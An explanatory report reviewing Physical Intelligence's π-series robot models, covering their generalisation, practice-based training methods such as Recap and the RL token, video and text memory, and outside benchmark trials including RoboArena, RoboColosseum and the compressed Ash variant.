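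On easier tests, the models improved steadily. π0.5, π0.6 and π0.7 all managed to set a table with a new kind of robot when the company had data for that task from several other kinds. When a small robot had to do a task for which only the large UR5e pair had supplied data, π0.5 did very badly and the two later models did well. In the hardest of these tests, a single large arm had to put shirts in a bag, a job transferred from two small arms, and π0.7 did clearly better than both earlier models.

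### The air fryer, with and without a coach

New tasks are harder than new robots because the model has to combine its skills in an unfamiliar order. The company had collected no demonstrations of cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer. According to the post by Ai and colleagues, when π0.7 was simply told to load the potato, it made a few false starts and completed only part of the task.

π0.7 did much better when a person talked it through the steps, such as opening the air fryer and picking up the potato, though it still had to find the right movements for each one. π0.5 and π0.6 did very poorly even with this help, mostly because they couldn't follow the commands well enough.

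After several coached sessions, the company used the spoken instructions to train the part of the system that chooses subtasks. The robot could then complete five tasks alone roughly as well as with a live coach, including toasting a bagel and tipping eight fake fries onto a plate. None of them required teleoperation. If coaching works as well outside the company's test kitchens, a customer could teach a robot some new jobs by talking to it instead of recording demonstrations. After this training, though, the task is no longer new to the robot.

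π0.7 did some shorter tasks without coaching. It could press the plunger of a coffee press, wipe a pair of headphones and spin a desk fan, although the company had collected no data for these tasks. Across the company's experiments, Ai and colleagues reported success rates that were often above 90% for familiar tasks. The rates were 60% to 80% for unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar pairings of task and robot, low enough that a robot would need a person nearby.

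### Whether the variety or the amount of data mattered

Removing a source of data from π0.5's training set also made the set smaller, so those tests couldn't fully separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. For π0.7, the company trained one version without the most varied 20% of its robot data and another without a random 20%. Removing the varied data hurt performance on the short unfamiliar tasks far more than removing the random data did. Both versions had the same amount of data, so something about the varied recordings must have caused the difference.

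This result supports the company's plan to gather data from many kinds of work, and it fits the study of human recordings. A less flattering explanation is that removing the most varied fifth may have taken away near matches to the test tasks as well as general experience, since recordings that happen to resemble those tasks are most likely to be in that fifth. The distinction hardly matters for common kitchen jobs, because a large dataset will contain something similar, but a customer with an unusual factory part can't count on that.

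### How to tell what is unseen

The company can check fairly easily that a home is new, because it knows where it recorded, and it can look up whether it ever recorded folding on a certain robot. A new task is much harder to verify, since parts of it may appear in recordings with other labels. The company searched at length for air fryers and found two recordings from one home in which a robot pushed the basket in, along with some data from the public DROID collection. Ai and colleagues write that they can't say for certain which tasks are truly unseen. They kept recordings from their generalisation tests out of the training data.

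They also argue that generalisation consists of recombining familiar pieces, and that users get the same benefit either way. That's reasonable as long as the training data contains those pieces. Developers can search a language model's training text for a phrase, but searching video for a movement is harder, so outsiders can't judge how far π0.7 went beyond its data.

The company's control over the tests raises other doubts. It chose which tasks to publish, and readers can't know how many others it dropped. Some points depend on judgement, such as those for the neatness of a sandwich or up to three of the six for a folded shirt, and scorers who know which model is running may be more generous to the new one. The company also used several values of β, and if it picked them by looking at the test results, the scores will be a little too high. It compared its new models only with its own earlier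 models and operators, so the experiments show that Physical Intelligence is improving but not that it is ahead of anybody else.

Most of these doubts would shrink if outsiders chose the tasks after the company finished training, ran the trials themselves and published every failure. They would also have to test the model on a robot that isn't in the training data, because a model for "any robot" will eventually have to control one it wasn't trained on.

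## Company experiments on speed, reliability and long tasks

Customers need robots that work quickly, rarely fail and can finish jobs lasting more than a few minutes. Between November 2025 and March 2026, Physical Intelligence published three methods aimed at these needs. Recap trains a model on the robot's own attempts at a task. The RL token uses a similar approach to train one short, precise movement in a few hours. Multi-Scale Embodied Memory lets a robot keep track of jobs that take up to 15 minutes. The company also tried a set of difficult household tasks using demonstrations alone, which shows how far a robot gets without practice. It ran and scored all of these tests itself.

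### The Robot Olympics

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson set robot developers 15 household tasks, with a bronze, a silver and a gold task in each of five events. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, he promised to mail real medals to the winners. He had thought home robots were 15 years away, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*.

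Three and a half months later, Physical Intelligence had demonstrated ten of the 15 tasks, according to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up*. The company did this by fine-tuning a model based on π0.6 on demonstrations of each task.

| Event | Best medal task completed | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Doors | Gold: going through a self-closing door with a lever handle | – |
| Laundry | Silver: turning a sock inside out | The gripper was too wide for the sleeve in the gold task, a dress shirt |
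| Tools | Gold: using a key | The robot took the key from a table, not from a person's hand |
| Fingertips | Silver: picking up with a dog-waste bag | The robot peeled an orange (gold) only with a tool, which broke the rules |
| Wet work | Gold: washing a greasy pan | – |

Most tasks took less than nine hours of data. Physical Intelligence reports an average success rate of 52% and average progress of 72%, and says the robots were often inconsistent. It doesn't give the number of trials or the rate for each task. For comparison, the company fine-tuned an ordinary image-and-text model with no earlier robot training, which never succeeded and averaged 9% progress. The earlier robot training therefore made a large difference, although a rival's robot model would have been a tougher comparison.

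Holson had chosen tasks he expected to be too hard for current methods. In comments quoted in Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, he said he had thought spreading peanut butter and wiping glass would need force sensing, and handling keys and socks would need hands with many fingers. He conceded he was wrong, since the robots did the tasks with only cameras and pincer grippers. This weakens Brooks's argument about touch, but the robots failed about half the time, so touch may still matter for doing such work reliably.

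### Why copying people stops short

Robots that only copy demonstrations typically succeed about half the time. Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025), the post that introduced Recap, says that it is not hard to get a robot to succeed half the time this way, but very hard to get it to succeed every time.

Part of the reason is that each added stage is another chance to fail. If a job has ten stages and the robot completes each one 95% of the time, it finishes the whole job only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). To finish 90% of the time, it must complete each stage about 99% of the time, which means making about one-fifth as many mistakes.

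Small errors also lead to larger ones. A robot that puts its gripper slightly in the wrong place sees a scene a little different from those in its training data. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from that data.

Copying also limits speed, because a robot that imitates a teleoperator learns the teleoperator's pace. The robot could instead learn from recordings of its own work, but only if there is a way to tell the good moments from the bad ones.

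That is difficult because a mistake may show only later. A robot making espresso has to lock the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the ground coffee, into the machine. If the robot grips the handle at the wrong angle, it will have trouble inserting the portafilter several steps later. The training method has to attribute that trouble to the grip and not the insertion, a problem known as credit assignment.

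### How Recap grades the robot's attempts

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe a cycle of practice and training:

1. They fine-tune the model on human demonstrations of the task.
2. The robot attempts the task hundreds of times, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an expert takes over when the robot makes a mistake and shows it how to recover.
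3. A second, smaller network, called the value function, learns to look at the camera images and estimate how many steps remain until the task is done.
4. A program uses these estimates to calculate an advantage for each action, which measures whether it went better or worse than expected.
5. They train the model again on all the recordings, adding a label that tells it whether each action was good.

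They can then repeat steps 2 to 5. Each time, they start from the general pretrained model rather than the previous round's model to keep it from drifting.

The reward in step 3 is −1 for every step the robot takes, 0 for finishing successfully, and a large penalty for failing. The value V of a situation is therefore minus the expected number of steps left, and it is very low if failure is likely. The advantage over the next N steps is:

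A = (rewards over N steps) + V(afterwards) − V(before)

Suppose the value function estimates that 100 steps remain, and ten steps later it estimates 80. The rewards for those ten steps add up to −10, so the advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = +10. It is positive because the robot got 20 steps closer to the end in ten steps.

| Estimated steps left | Ten steps later | Advantage | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
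| 100 | 80 | +10 | Faster than expected |
| 100 | 90 | 0 | As expected |
| 100 | 100 | −10 | No progress |
| 100 | 130 | −40 | A mistake that will cost time |

The last row shows the pattern expected from a crooked grip on the portafilter. Once the value function has learned from enough attempts that such a grip leads to failed insertions, its estimate gets worse at the moment of the grip, well before the insertion fails.

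In practice, Amin and colleagues look 50 steps ahead, or one second, and rescale the values so that tasks of different lengths are comparable. They set the cutoff between good and bad by percentage rather than at zero, usually labeling about 40% of the practice data as good. The +10 in the example would therefore earn a good label only if it exceeded that cutoff. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they labeled only 10% as good, because the robot already succeeded most of the time and they mainly wanted it to get faster.

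The label is text in the model's prompt, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". The prompt on a working robot always contains the positive label, and π0.7's later quality labels are used the same way.

Human corrections always get a positive label. Amin and colleagues admit that this assumes the experts are always right, and that taking over mid-movement is disruptive. Corrections help with large mistakes but don't make the robot faster. In the T-shirt task, the robot was so close to the operators' speed that they found it hard to correct, so it learned from unassisted practice alone.

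Recap uses a value function to identify the best of what the robot has tried, but the robot finds new strategies only through random variation in its movements or a person's correction. This works if the robot is already fairly competent, and Amin and colleagues say there is plenty of room to improve how it explores.

### Results for espresso, laundry and boxes

Amin and colleagues tested Recap on two-armed robots. The table shows how strict each task was, how much the robots practised, and how the results differed from those of the same model trained only up to step 1.

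| Task | Definition of success | Practice attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double espresso | Served within 200 seconds without a spill or a dropped part | 414 alone, 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, success above 90% |
| T-shirts and shorts | One item folded and stacked within 200 seconds | 300 alone in each of two rounds | Throughput up 50%, success above 90% |
| Mixed laundry, scored on a button-up shirt | Folded and stacked within 500 seconds | 450 alone, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, success below 90% |
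| Cardboard box | Folded and stacked within 600 seconds | 600 alone, 360 with corrections in each of two rounds | Throughput doubled, about 90% success at folding and at labelling |

The failure rate fell by about half for espresso and mixed laundry. The company's post makes the stronger claim that the success rate for espresso more than doubled, which is inconsistent with failures halving. A success rate can double to just over 90% only if it started at about 45%, and failures would then have fallen more than fivefold. The halving is the safer figure to rely on.

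Since the comparison model had learned from the same demonstrations, practice and corrections probably caused the improvement. Box throughput, however, fell after the first round and doubled only after the second. Most of the remaining box failures happened because the robot exceeded the limit of ten minutes per box, which is a very long time for a packing job.

Amin and colleagues also tried two established reinforcement learning methods, PPO and advantage-weighted regression, on the T-shirt data. Neither improved much on the model trained only on demonstrations. Recap's advantage is partly practical, because it only adds a label to ordinary training, while PPO requires calculating how likely the model was to choose each action, which is hard for a model trained with flow matching.

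In a narrower experiment, the robot had to fold one orange T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where it often got this wrong. It succeeded 97% of the time after two rounds of 600 attempts. Amin and colleagues credit practice alone, but their appendix also lists 658 corrected attempts for this experiment, so human corrections may have helped too.

Each of these models is a specialist in one task, unlike π0.7, which later matched them.

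### Practising one movement with an RL token

In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) trained a very small network to adjust the commands of a model with about 5 billion parameters, without changing the model itself. Retraining the large model on hundreds of long attempts is a slow way to fix one difficult movement, such as fitting a screwdriver into a screw.

Xu and colleagues first fine-tuned π0.6 on 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations of the task, then froze it. They added a network that compresses the backbone's image tokens into a single one, called the RL token, and trained it together with a second network that reconstructs the original tokens from the RL token alone. Reconstruction works only if the RL token retains the important information about the scene, so this training makes the token a good summary.

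Two small networks, an actor and a critic, then learn from the token while the robot practises. The actor receives the token, the arm's position and the next ten commands that π0.6 proposes, which cover a fifth of a second. It outputs its own version of those commands. The critic predicts how well the actor's commands will work. Because these networks have only two or three layers, the robot can update them hundreds of times a second.

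Training adjusts the actor to reduce this quantity:

−Q(x, a) + β‖a − ã‖²

Here x is the actor's information about the situation, a is its commands, ã is π0.6's proposal and Q is the critic's score. The first term rewards commands that the critic scores highly, and the second penalises departures from the proposal. The actor therefore stays close to what π0.6 would do unless the critic scores a different command clearly higher. During training the program hides the proposal half of the time, because the actor might otherwise copy it.

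The robot gets a reward of 1 for success, discounted for each step it takes to get there, so the actor learns to be quick as well as accurate. At an assumed discount of 1% per step, success 228 steps away would be worth 0.10 now, while success 66 steps away would be worth 0.52.

Those two step counts come from the network-cable test in Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026):

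| Who plugged in the cable | Median steps | Seconds at 50 steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| π0.6 after fine-tuning | 228 | 4.6 |
| Expert teleoperators | 146 | 2.9 |
| π0.6 with the trained actor | 66 | 1.3 |

Half of the trained robot's attempts were faster than every human demonstration in the dataset. π0.6 tended to touch the port, back away and try again, while the trained robot pushed the connector in with one smooth motion. If it missed, it kept pressing and wiggled, a technique that nobody had demonstrated and that was better than the demonstrators' own. Training took two hours, with 15 minutes spent collecting robot data and the rest spent on resetting the scene and other overhead.

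The timings cover only the hardest part of each task, though, which lasted 5 to 20 seconds of a task that took 30 to 120. If a robot does 15 seconds of a 60-second job three times as fast, the whole job still takes 50 seconds. The method helps a business more when the hard part is also where the robot fails.

Driving a tiny screw is such a case. The tip of the screwdriver is ten centimetres from the gripper, which magnifies every small rotation of the hand. Success rose from 20% to 65%, so the robot still failed about a third of the time. Xu and colleagues ran 50 trials per task on the hard part alone, but no whole number of successes in 50 gives 65%, so the figure may be rounded or come from their tests of the full task. Even with only 20 trials, an improvement that large would be unlikely to be luck.

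Several other methods did worse than the RL token on the network cable task. HIL-SERL and PLD, which choose one command at a time, failed to learn it properly. The comparison is a little unfair to HIL-SERL, which was designed for robots that take 10 commands a second rather than the 50 used here. Imitating the human corrections succeeded about as often as the RL token but was much slower, which supports the company's view that robots gain something from practice that they can't get from corrections.

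Liyiming Ke, who helped develop the RL token, thinks current reinforcement learning methods for robots are still rough but advancing quickly, according to China Research Collective's *Member's Commentary*. She considers fine manipulation and active perception (moving to see better) the largest technical obstacles to using robots in the real world.

### Remembering what has already happened

π0.6 normally chooses its movements from the current camera images alone. This is enough for folding a shirt, because the shirt shows how far the robot has got. It isn't enough for making coffee, because the robot can't tell by looking into a grinder whether it has added one scoop or two.

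A robot with four cameras can't process 15 minutes of video several times a second, so storing every image isn't a practical solution to this. *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) gave π0.6 a video memory for the last few seconds and a text memory for everything before that.

The video memory holds up to 18 past and present frames, covering 54 seconds. In every fourth layer, the image encoder can also use information from the same patch in earlier frames when it processes each patch of the current one. It then passes on only the current frame, which now includes information about the past, so the backbone has no more tokens to process than it would without the memory.

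Comparing each patch only with its own past greatly reduces the number of comparisons. With n patches per picture and K pictures, comparing all patches with each other takes n²K² comparisons, while the method of Torne and colleagues takes Kn² + nK². For 1,000 patches and 18 pictures, that is about 18 million comparisons instead of 324 million.

The text memory is a short summary that the model writes for itself and updates whenever it chooses the next subtask. For example, it might add "picked up a bowl" to a note that it has put a plate in the cabinet. To create training examples, the researchers gave a language model the list of subtasks in each recording and asked it to keep only what would matter later. For instance, three bowls of different colours become "three bowls in the top right cabinet".

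A plain list of all past subtasks worked much worse than the summary. In human demonstrations, "pick up bowl" usually appears once, because people rarely drop the bowl. A robot may need four tries, which produces a list unlike any in the training data. The summary avoids this problem because the model changes it only after the robot succeeds.

Torne and colleagues tested the system on two long jobs. In one, the robot fetched the ingredients and cookware for a recipe, in kitchens that were not in the training data. In the other, it cleaned a kitchen, which included wiping the counter, putting food away and washing dishes with soap. Each version of the model had ten trials per job or recipe. π0.6 struggled without memory, and the full system did much better. The system needed both kinds of memory. Without the video memory, the robot sometimes washed the same plate indefinitely. The text memory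 helped it keep track of the recipe and close doors it had opened.

The scores are again based on points rather than finished jobs. A robot that averaged 95% of the points might complete all of a kitchen's roughly eight subtasks in only 66% of trials.

The robot also made a grilled cheese sandwich, which required it to remember how long each side had been cooking. Any time between 30 seconds and three minutes counted as correct, so the task tested whether the robot remembered to flip the sandwich more than how well it timed the flip.

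Memory also helped with some short tasks. In one, the robot had to open a fridge with no sign of which side its door opened on. Torne and colleagues fine-tuned π0.6 with and without memory on the same human corrections, and the version with memory was much better at trying the other side after a failed pull. Without memory, the robot has no record of its last attempt, so it may repeat the same mistake.

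Adding memory can make a robot perform worse if it learns to repeat its last movement instead of looking at the scene, a problem Physical Intelligence calls causal confusion. The new model avoided this, matching π0.6 on tasks that need no memory, such as folding shirts and building boxes. Torne and colleagues attribute this to the variety of their training data. A version that received its video memory only during fine-tuning was noticeably worse at using it, so customers probably can't add a good memory to an older model themselves.

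The long jobs required long instructions. For fried rice, the prompt listed every item, the drawer, cabinet or fridge that held it, and where to put it, so the robot had to keep track of a list but did not have to work out what the recipe needed or where to look. In the conference talk *Short and Long-Term Memory as an Essential Ingredient for Long-Horizon Manipulation*, Torne (2026) said that much research remained to be done on longer sequences, better compression and learning from mistakes during a task.

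### How long a robot can work alone

The company's best-known evidence of reliability is a set of long recordings of π\*0.6. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours according to the paper, or from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m. (18 hours) according to the post. Another took over two hours to fold 50 unfamiliar pieces of laundry in a new home, or roughly two and a half minutes per piece. A third assembled 59 chocolate boxes in a factory.

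The company says these runs were uninterrupted, but the robot probably still made mistakes. A robot that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 0.5% chance of folding 50 items in a row correctly, and the measured success rate for the hardest laundry was below 90%. Either these runs went unusually well or the robot kept going after its mistakes. Being able to keep going is useful, but the company hasn't published how many attempts failed during the runs or how often a person stepped in.

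A 90% success rate is far too low for work without supervision. Suppose a robot makes 20 attempts an hour and every failure needs a person. At 90%, it would need help twice an hour. To need help only once in an eight-hour shift, it would have to succeed 99.4% of the time, which means halving the failure rate four more times. Recap roughly halved it for espresso, but nobody has shown that further rounds would keep doing so. A tester would also need to see about 480 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the robot fails less than once in 160 attempts.

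Some failures don't require a person to step in, however. A box that takes 11 minutes counts as a failure in the company's test but is still usable. The company's partners can count how often a person has to step in at their own sites.

None of these experiments measured wear. Xu and colleagues mention it as a reason to keep practice short, since every failed attempt strains the robot, but they don't report how long grippers, cables or motors lasted. Even 18 hours is too short to show this, because a robot working two shifts a day reaches that in little more than a day, and parts may take months to wear out.

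There is also little evidence of how well the robots work in changed surroundings. The laundry run in a new home is encouraging, and the memory tests took place in unfamiliar kitchens. But Amin and colleagues report no test of their espresso model on a different coffee machine, and a robot that practices on one machine could well learn habits that suit only that one.

The human help looks affordable for a single job. The box robots made 1,920 practice attempts in two rounds. If each lasted the full ten minutes, with one person watching throughout, that would take 320 hours, costing $6,400 at an assumed $20 an hour. A factory that folds the same box for years could easily afford this, plus the first demonstrations and the robots' time. How much practice a new box needs, which Amin and colleagues didn't test, would matter more to a firm that changes its packaging every few months.

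## Tests by outside researchers using the published models

Physical Intelligence has published the weights of its earlier models, so other laboratories can run them on their own robots. In the largest set of outside trials, π0.5 learned new tasks from demonstrations better than most rivals, but it ranked low on tasks it hadn't been trained on, which every model usually failed. Nobody outside the company seems to have run a comparable test of π0.6 or π0.7.

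### The openpi release

The company released a public repository, openpi, on 4 February 2025. It contained the base versions of π0 and π0-FAST, code for running and fine-tuning them, and several versions already fine-tuned for common research robots (Physical Intelligence, 2025). One of these robots is the DROID set-up, a Franka arm on a movable table. Most outside tests use it because many universities own one and it has a large public dataset.

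In the post, the company warned that π0, which it had developed for its own robots, "may or may not work for you". It has since published π0.5, but that model was not yet public when the first big outside comparison took place in June 2025.

vrfai's *π0.5 (pi05)*, a conversion of the model for a lightweight program, lists the version it started from as licensed under Apache-2.0. That licence lets anyone use, change and sell the software if they keep the required notices. Other firms have also adapted π0.5, including the chipmaker Qualcomm, which offers a version for its own devices.

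A tester who has a model's weights can choose tasks the developer has never seen, hide the model's name from the people scoring it, and train all the models being compared on the same data. The published files also stay the same, so another laboratory can repeat the test later. But outsiders can only do this with models whose weights the company has published. Researchers who ran trials in autumn 2026 still used π0.5, which the company had introduced a year before π0.7.

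### Blind trials at seven universities

The first outside trials were informal. A group at the University of Pennsylvania had early access to π0 but found it hard to benchmark everything a general model might do, according to *Evaluating pi0 in the Wild*, by Wang, Leonard and colleagues. They instead tried π0 on whatever tasks seemed relevant, which they called "vibe-checking". This method is good for discovering odd failures but poor for comparing models, because the testers know which model is running and can stop whenever they like.

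Several members of that group then helped to build something stricter. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, organised trials at seven universities, all on the DROID robot. Each comparison went like this:

1. A central server picked two models at random and gave the tester only their network addresses.
2. The tester arranged a scene, chose a task and wrote an instruction.
3. The robot attempted the task with one model, the tester put everything back, and the robot tried again with the other.
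4. The tester gave each attempt a progress score from 0 to 100, said which model was better, and explained why.

The testers made 612 comparisons. To check the resulting ranking, they also ran the other five models on each task, which brought the total to 4,284 attempts.

π0-FAST came first, in a version fine-tuned on the DROID data. It had no competition from other companies, though. The researchers included every public model that could work on a DROID robot in new surroundings, and all seven used either π0 or PaliGemma, the Google model underneath it. The ranking therefore says little about Physical Intelligence's rivals, but it does test the company's design choices. Models that wrote movements as FAST tokens were better at following instructions than those that used flow matching, and the model that used simple bins did badly at almost everything. Both findings match what the company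 had reported from its own laboratory.

The trials were not fully independent of the company. Karl Pertsch, a lead author, had also led the work on FAST, and co-founders Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine were among the senior authors. Blind scoring at seven universities made it hard for any of them to sway the result.

The testers' comments give a more mixed picture of the winner. π0-FAST was good at picking things up and putting them somewhere, and it often tried again after missing. It lost more often when the job involved wiping, erasing or opening a drawer, and sometimes it froze or took the wrong object. (An AI model compiled this summary. Atreya and colleagues checked it against the win rates, which supported it for most kinds of task.)

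The researchers also compared their method with the test in the original FAST paper, which used 17 tasks and 44 attempts per model. Their distributed trials ranked the seven models much more accurately. A small set of fixed tasks can therefore rank models wrongly even when testers are careful, which is a reason for caution about the company's other in-house comparisons.

### Learning from 100 demonstrations

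Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, *RoboColosseum*, between 17 September and 28 October 2026. The first of its two parts resembles what a customer of Physical Intelligence would do. The researchers chose five tasks for each of four kinds of robot and recorded 100 demonstrations per task by teleoperation. They then fine-tuned five VLAs on the same recordings and gave each model 25 attempts at each task.

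| Robot | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 (NVIDIA) | MolmoAct2 | G0.5 | LingBot-VLA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101, a cheap single arm | 77.6% | 82.4% | 59.2% | 40.0% | 36.8% |
| Franka arm, DROID set-up | 84.0% | 42.4% | 54.4% | 16.0% | 40.8% |
| YAM, a pair of arms | 93.6% | 20.0% | 49.6% | 75.2% | 30.4% |
| Unitree G1, a humanoid | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These are rates of complete success, and each is an average over 125 attempts. π0.5's leads on the Franka and YAM robots are much too large to be luck. GR00T's lead on the SO-101 is about one standard error, so the two models may well be equally good there. Several of the researchers had helped develop MolmoAct2, which makes their finding in favour of π0.5 more convincing.

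This is the best outside evidence for the company's fine-tuning business. It shows that an ordinary robotics team can record 100 demonstrations, without help from Physical Intelligence, and get a robot that usually works. The conditions were favourable because the team recorded the demonstrations on the same robot and in the same place as the test. Most of the tasks were also short, such as putting a mug on a coaster or sweeping with a dustpan.

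A model that usually works can still leave a lot for a person to do. When π0.5 had to close a laptop, it got the lid at least nearly shut in all 25 attempts but closed it fully in only 17, for a progress score of 92% and a success rate of 68%.

π0.5 failed all 125 attempts on the humanoid, which counts against the goal of controlling any robot. A model with a true success rate of 2.4% would fail that many in a row only about 5% of the time, so π0.5's average rate was probably lower. Its average progress of 16.3% put it fourth of the five. But the humanoid had harder tasks than the other robots, including carrying a box, hanging up keys and loading a washing machine. Some of the failure may be due to the tasks rather than the robot's body, and more demonstrations might have helped.

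### Unfamiliar tasks without practice

In the second part of the study, the models got no training on the tasks. Operators took the robots to 124 sites, including offices, homes, parks and factories, mostly in Singapore, Malaysia and China. They made up tasks from whatever was at hand and made 5,699 comparisons, each between two models, without knowing which models they were. Besides the five VLAs, Nguyen and colleagues tested three general-purpose AI models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7.

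Because every comparison used a different task, simply counting wins would reward a model that happened to get easy ones. The researchers therefore estimated an ability θ for each model and a difficulty β for each task, using a formula borrowed from educational testing:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A model succeeds half the time if its ability equals the task's difficulty, and about 12% of the time if its ability is two units lower. The program lowers its estimate of a task's difficulty when both models succeed and raises the estimate when both fail. The leaderboard converts θ to the scale used in chess ratings, on which 100 extra points multiply the odds of success by 1.78. For example, 100 extra points would raise a model's success rate on a set of tasks from 10% to about 16.5%.

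Nguyen and colleagues sorted the tasks into six categories, such as stacking, opening and using tools, and no model succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category. Across all the models, the success rate was 30.7% on tasks that people had rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and 0.4% on tasks rated 9 or 10. The general-purpose models did about as well as the VLAs.

π0.5 came last of the five VLAs on the Franka arm and fourth on the pair of arms, the two robots on which it had been best after fine-tuning. There are several possible reasons for the reversal. The two parts used different tasks, different starting versions of each model and different measures. On two of the robots, the versions in the second part had learned from datasets made by MolmoAct2's developers, which may have favoured MolmoAct2. It was the best VLA in all six categories.

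The low ranking on these two robots is probably not due to which sites the operators happened to visit. Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split the sites into two random halves and ranked the models separately in each. For both robots, the two halves put about 85% of the pairs of models in the same order. For the SO-101, the figure was only 59%, not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

The company tested π0.5 in unfamiliar homes, but on tasks it had already trained on. The outside trials changed the tasks as well, and used robots and data that the company hadn't chosen, so they don't disprove the company's results. Still, a customer who expects to download π0.5 onto a new robot and have it follow orders right away will probably be disappointed.

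### Why a high score can collapse

A robot that succeeds 93.6% of the time on practised tasks and rarely on others may have learned something narrower than the task. Suppose a bowl is in the same place in every recording. A model can do equally well in training by learning to find the bowl or by learning to reach for that spot. Either method also works in a test with the bowl in its usual place, but if somebody moves the bowl 20 centimetres, only a model that learned to find it will pick it up.

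The same can happen with words. If the training examples from a certain kitchen always include the instruction to close the drawer, the model can fit them without learning what the instruction means, and it will close the drawer when asked to open it.

An unfamiliar scene can also make every stage of a job less reliable. If the success rate for each of five stages drops from 98% to 80%, the rate for the whole job drops from about 90% to 33%. VLAs in unfamiliar scenes often head for the right object but get the exact movement wrong, so a robot can appear to understand the job and still fail most attempts.

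Simulation makes it easier to change one thing at a time. LIBERO-PRO takes a widely used set of simulated tasks and moves the objects, alters the surroundings or changes the instructions. π0.5 succeeded in 53.7% of attempts across LIBERO-PRO's 20 groups of tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Hugging Face blog reports smaller Ash robot models fit on board* (2026).

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Representations for World-Action Modeling*, list results from two other simulated benchmarks:

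| Benchmark | π0 | π0.5 | Best model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0, plain scenes | 65.9% | 82.7% | 93.6% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, randomised scenes | 58.4% | 76.8% | 93.6% |
| RoboDojo | 1.5% | 6.9% | 8.8% |

Randomising the scenes lowered π0.5's score on RoboTwin by only about six percentage points, probably because the training data included 25,000 recordings of randomised scenes as well as 2,500 of plain ones. A model is more likely to learn to locate objects if their positions vary in training. The two sets together came to 550 recordings per task, whereas on RoboDojo Jiang and colleagues trained their own model on 100 per task. RoboDojo also tests precision, memory and long jobs, so its low scores have more than one cause. π0.5 scored 14.7% on the long jobs and 1.7% on the category for open-ended instructions.

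Jiang and colleagues' proposed method scored best on RoboTwin, so they had an interest in the comparison. The RoboDojo scores are less open to suspicion of bias, because another group's model outscored theirs.

### How quickly the models have improved and aged

Outside tests agree with the company that each generation has been better than the last. NVIDIA publishes a leaderboard for RoboLab, a simulated benchmark of 120 tabletop tasks, with results in three groups:

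| Model | First group | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 27 of 420 (6.4%) | 16 of 840 (1.9%) | 1 of 220 (0.5%) |
| π0-FAST | 98 of 420 (23.3%) | 74 of 840 (8.8%) | 14 of 220 (6.4%) |
| π0.5 | 142 of 420 (33.8%) | 200 of 840 (23.8%) | 48 of 220 (21.8%) |

π0.5 did far better than π0 in a test run by a competitor that makes its own robot models, but it now ranks only 15th on that test's leaderboard. An earlier review, *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, listed it second on an NVIDIA benchmark, apparently the same one.

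Results on MolmoSpaces, a test in simulated homes from the Allen Institute for AI, show similar progress. π0.5 had the highest success rate on the "Open" part of the test as of May 2026, at 22.7%, compared with 11% for π0 and 9.5% for MolmoAct2, according to Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results. A 22.7% success rate would still be too low to be useful in a real home.

### Ash, a smaller π0.5

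Multiverse Computing, which specialises in shrinking AI models, used the open weights to make two versions of π0.5, called Ash, which it released on 4 December 2026. Each is about 60% smaller than the original, and both fit on a Jetson Orin Nano Super, a computer small enough to go inside a robot. The original ran out of memory on that computer at full precision, although EconoTimes notes that another team had got it running there with different software.

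The company also reported higher scores than the original:

| Simulated test | π0.5 | Ash |
|---|---|---|
| MolmoSpaces, nine tasks in homes | 20.5% | 30.8% |
| RoboLab, 120 tabletop tasks | 30.6% | 41.8% |
| LIBERO-PRO, changed scenes and instructions | 53.7% | 58.1% |

Compression doesn't normally improve a model, and Multiverse attributes most of the MolmoSpaces gain to extra training data. Barlark's *Ash Fits on the Robot. The Benchmark Lead Is Mostly Homework* (2026), an article written by an AI model, gives separate figures for compression and training. A full-size π0.5 with further training on simulated data scored 29.9% on MolmoSpaces, so the training accounts for 9.4 of the 10.3 points gained. On LIBERO-PRO, the compressed model scored 53.9% before any training on varied tasks, about the same as the original.

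Compression barely reduced performance, and training on simulated data improved results in simulated tests. Whether that training helps on a real robot is unknown, since Multiverse has reported no success rates from one. Multiverse also ran both models itself and used benchmark results to choose which version of Ash to release, which tends to slightly overstate the chosen version's performance. Results also depend on the test set-up. According to Barlark, the public MolmoSpaces entry for π0.5 is 17.8%, nearly three points below Multiverse's own run, because the two used different software to connect the model to the simulator.

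Ash's size may matter more to a customer than its scores. Barlark reports that Ash can make a decision about every 250 milliseconds on the small Jetson. In earlier measurements, π0.5 took 954 milliseconds on a larger Jetson with different software. A robot with a poor network connection could use a model like Ash without relying on Physical Intelligence's servers, and its owner might not need to pay the company.

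### Testing a model without its weights

Physical Intelligence could put π0.7 through a blind test without publishing the model. RoboArena runs each model on its developer's own servers, and Atreya and colleagues designed it that way partly so that companies could enter models they want to keep private. Nguyen and colleagues tested three closed models over APIs. Keeping π0.7's weights private is therefore a poor reason for having no outside results.

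Developers with access to the company's test service could also run trials. The company would have to promise not to change the hosted model during the trials, because otherwise nobody could repeat the work. Customers upload their demonstrations before fine-tuning, so the company could learn in advance what the developers planned to test.

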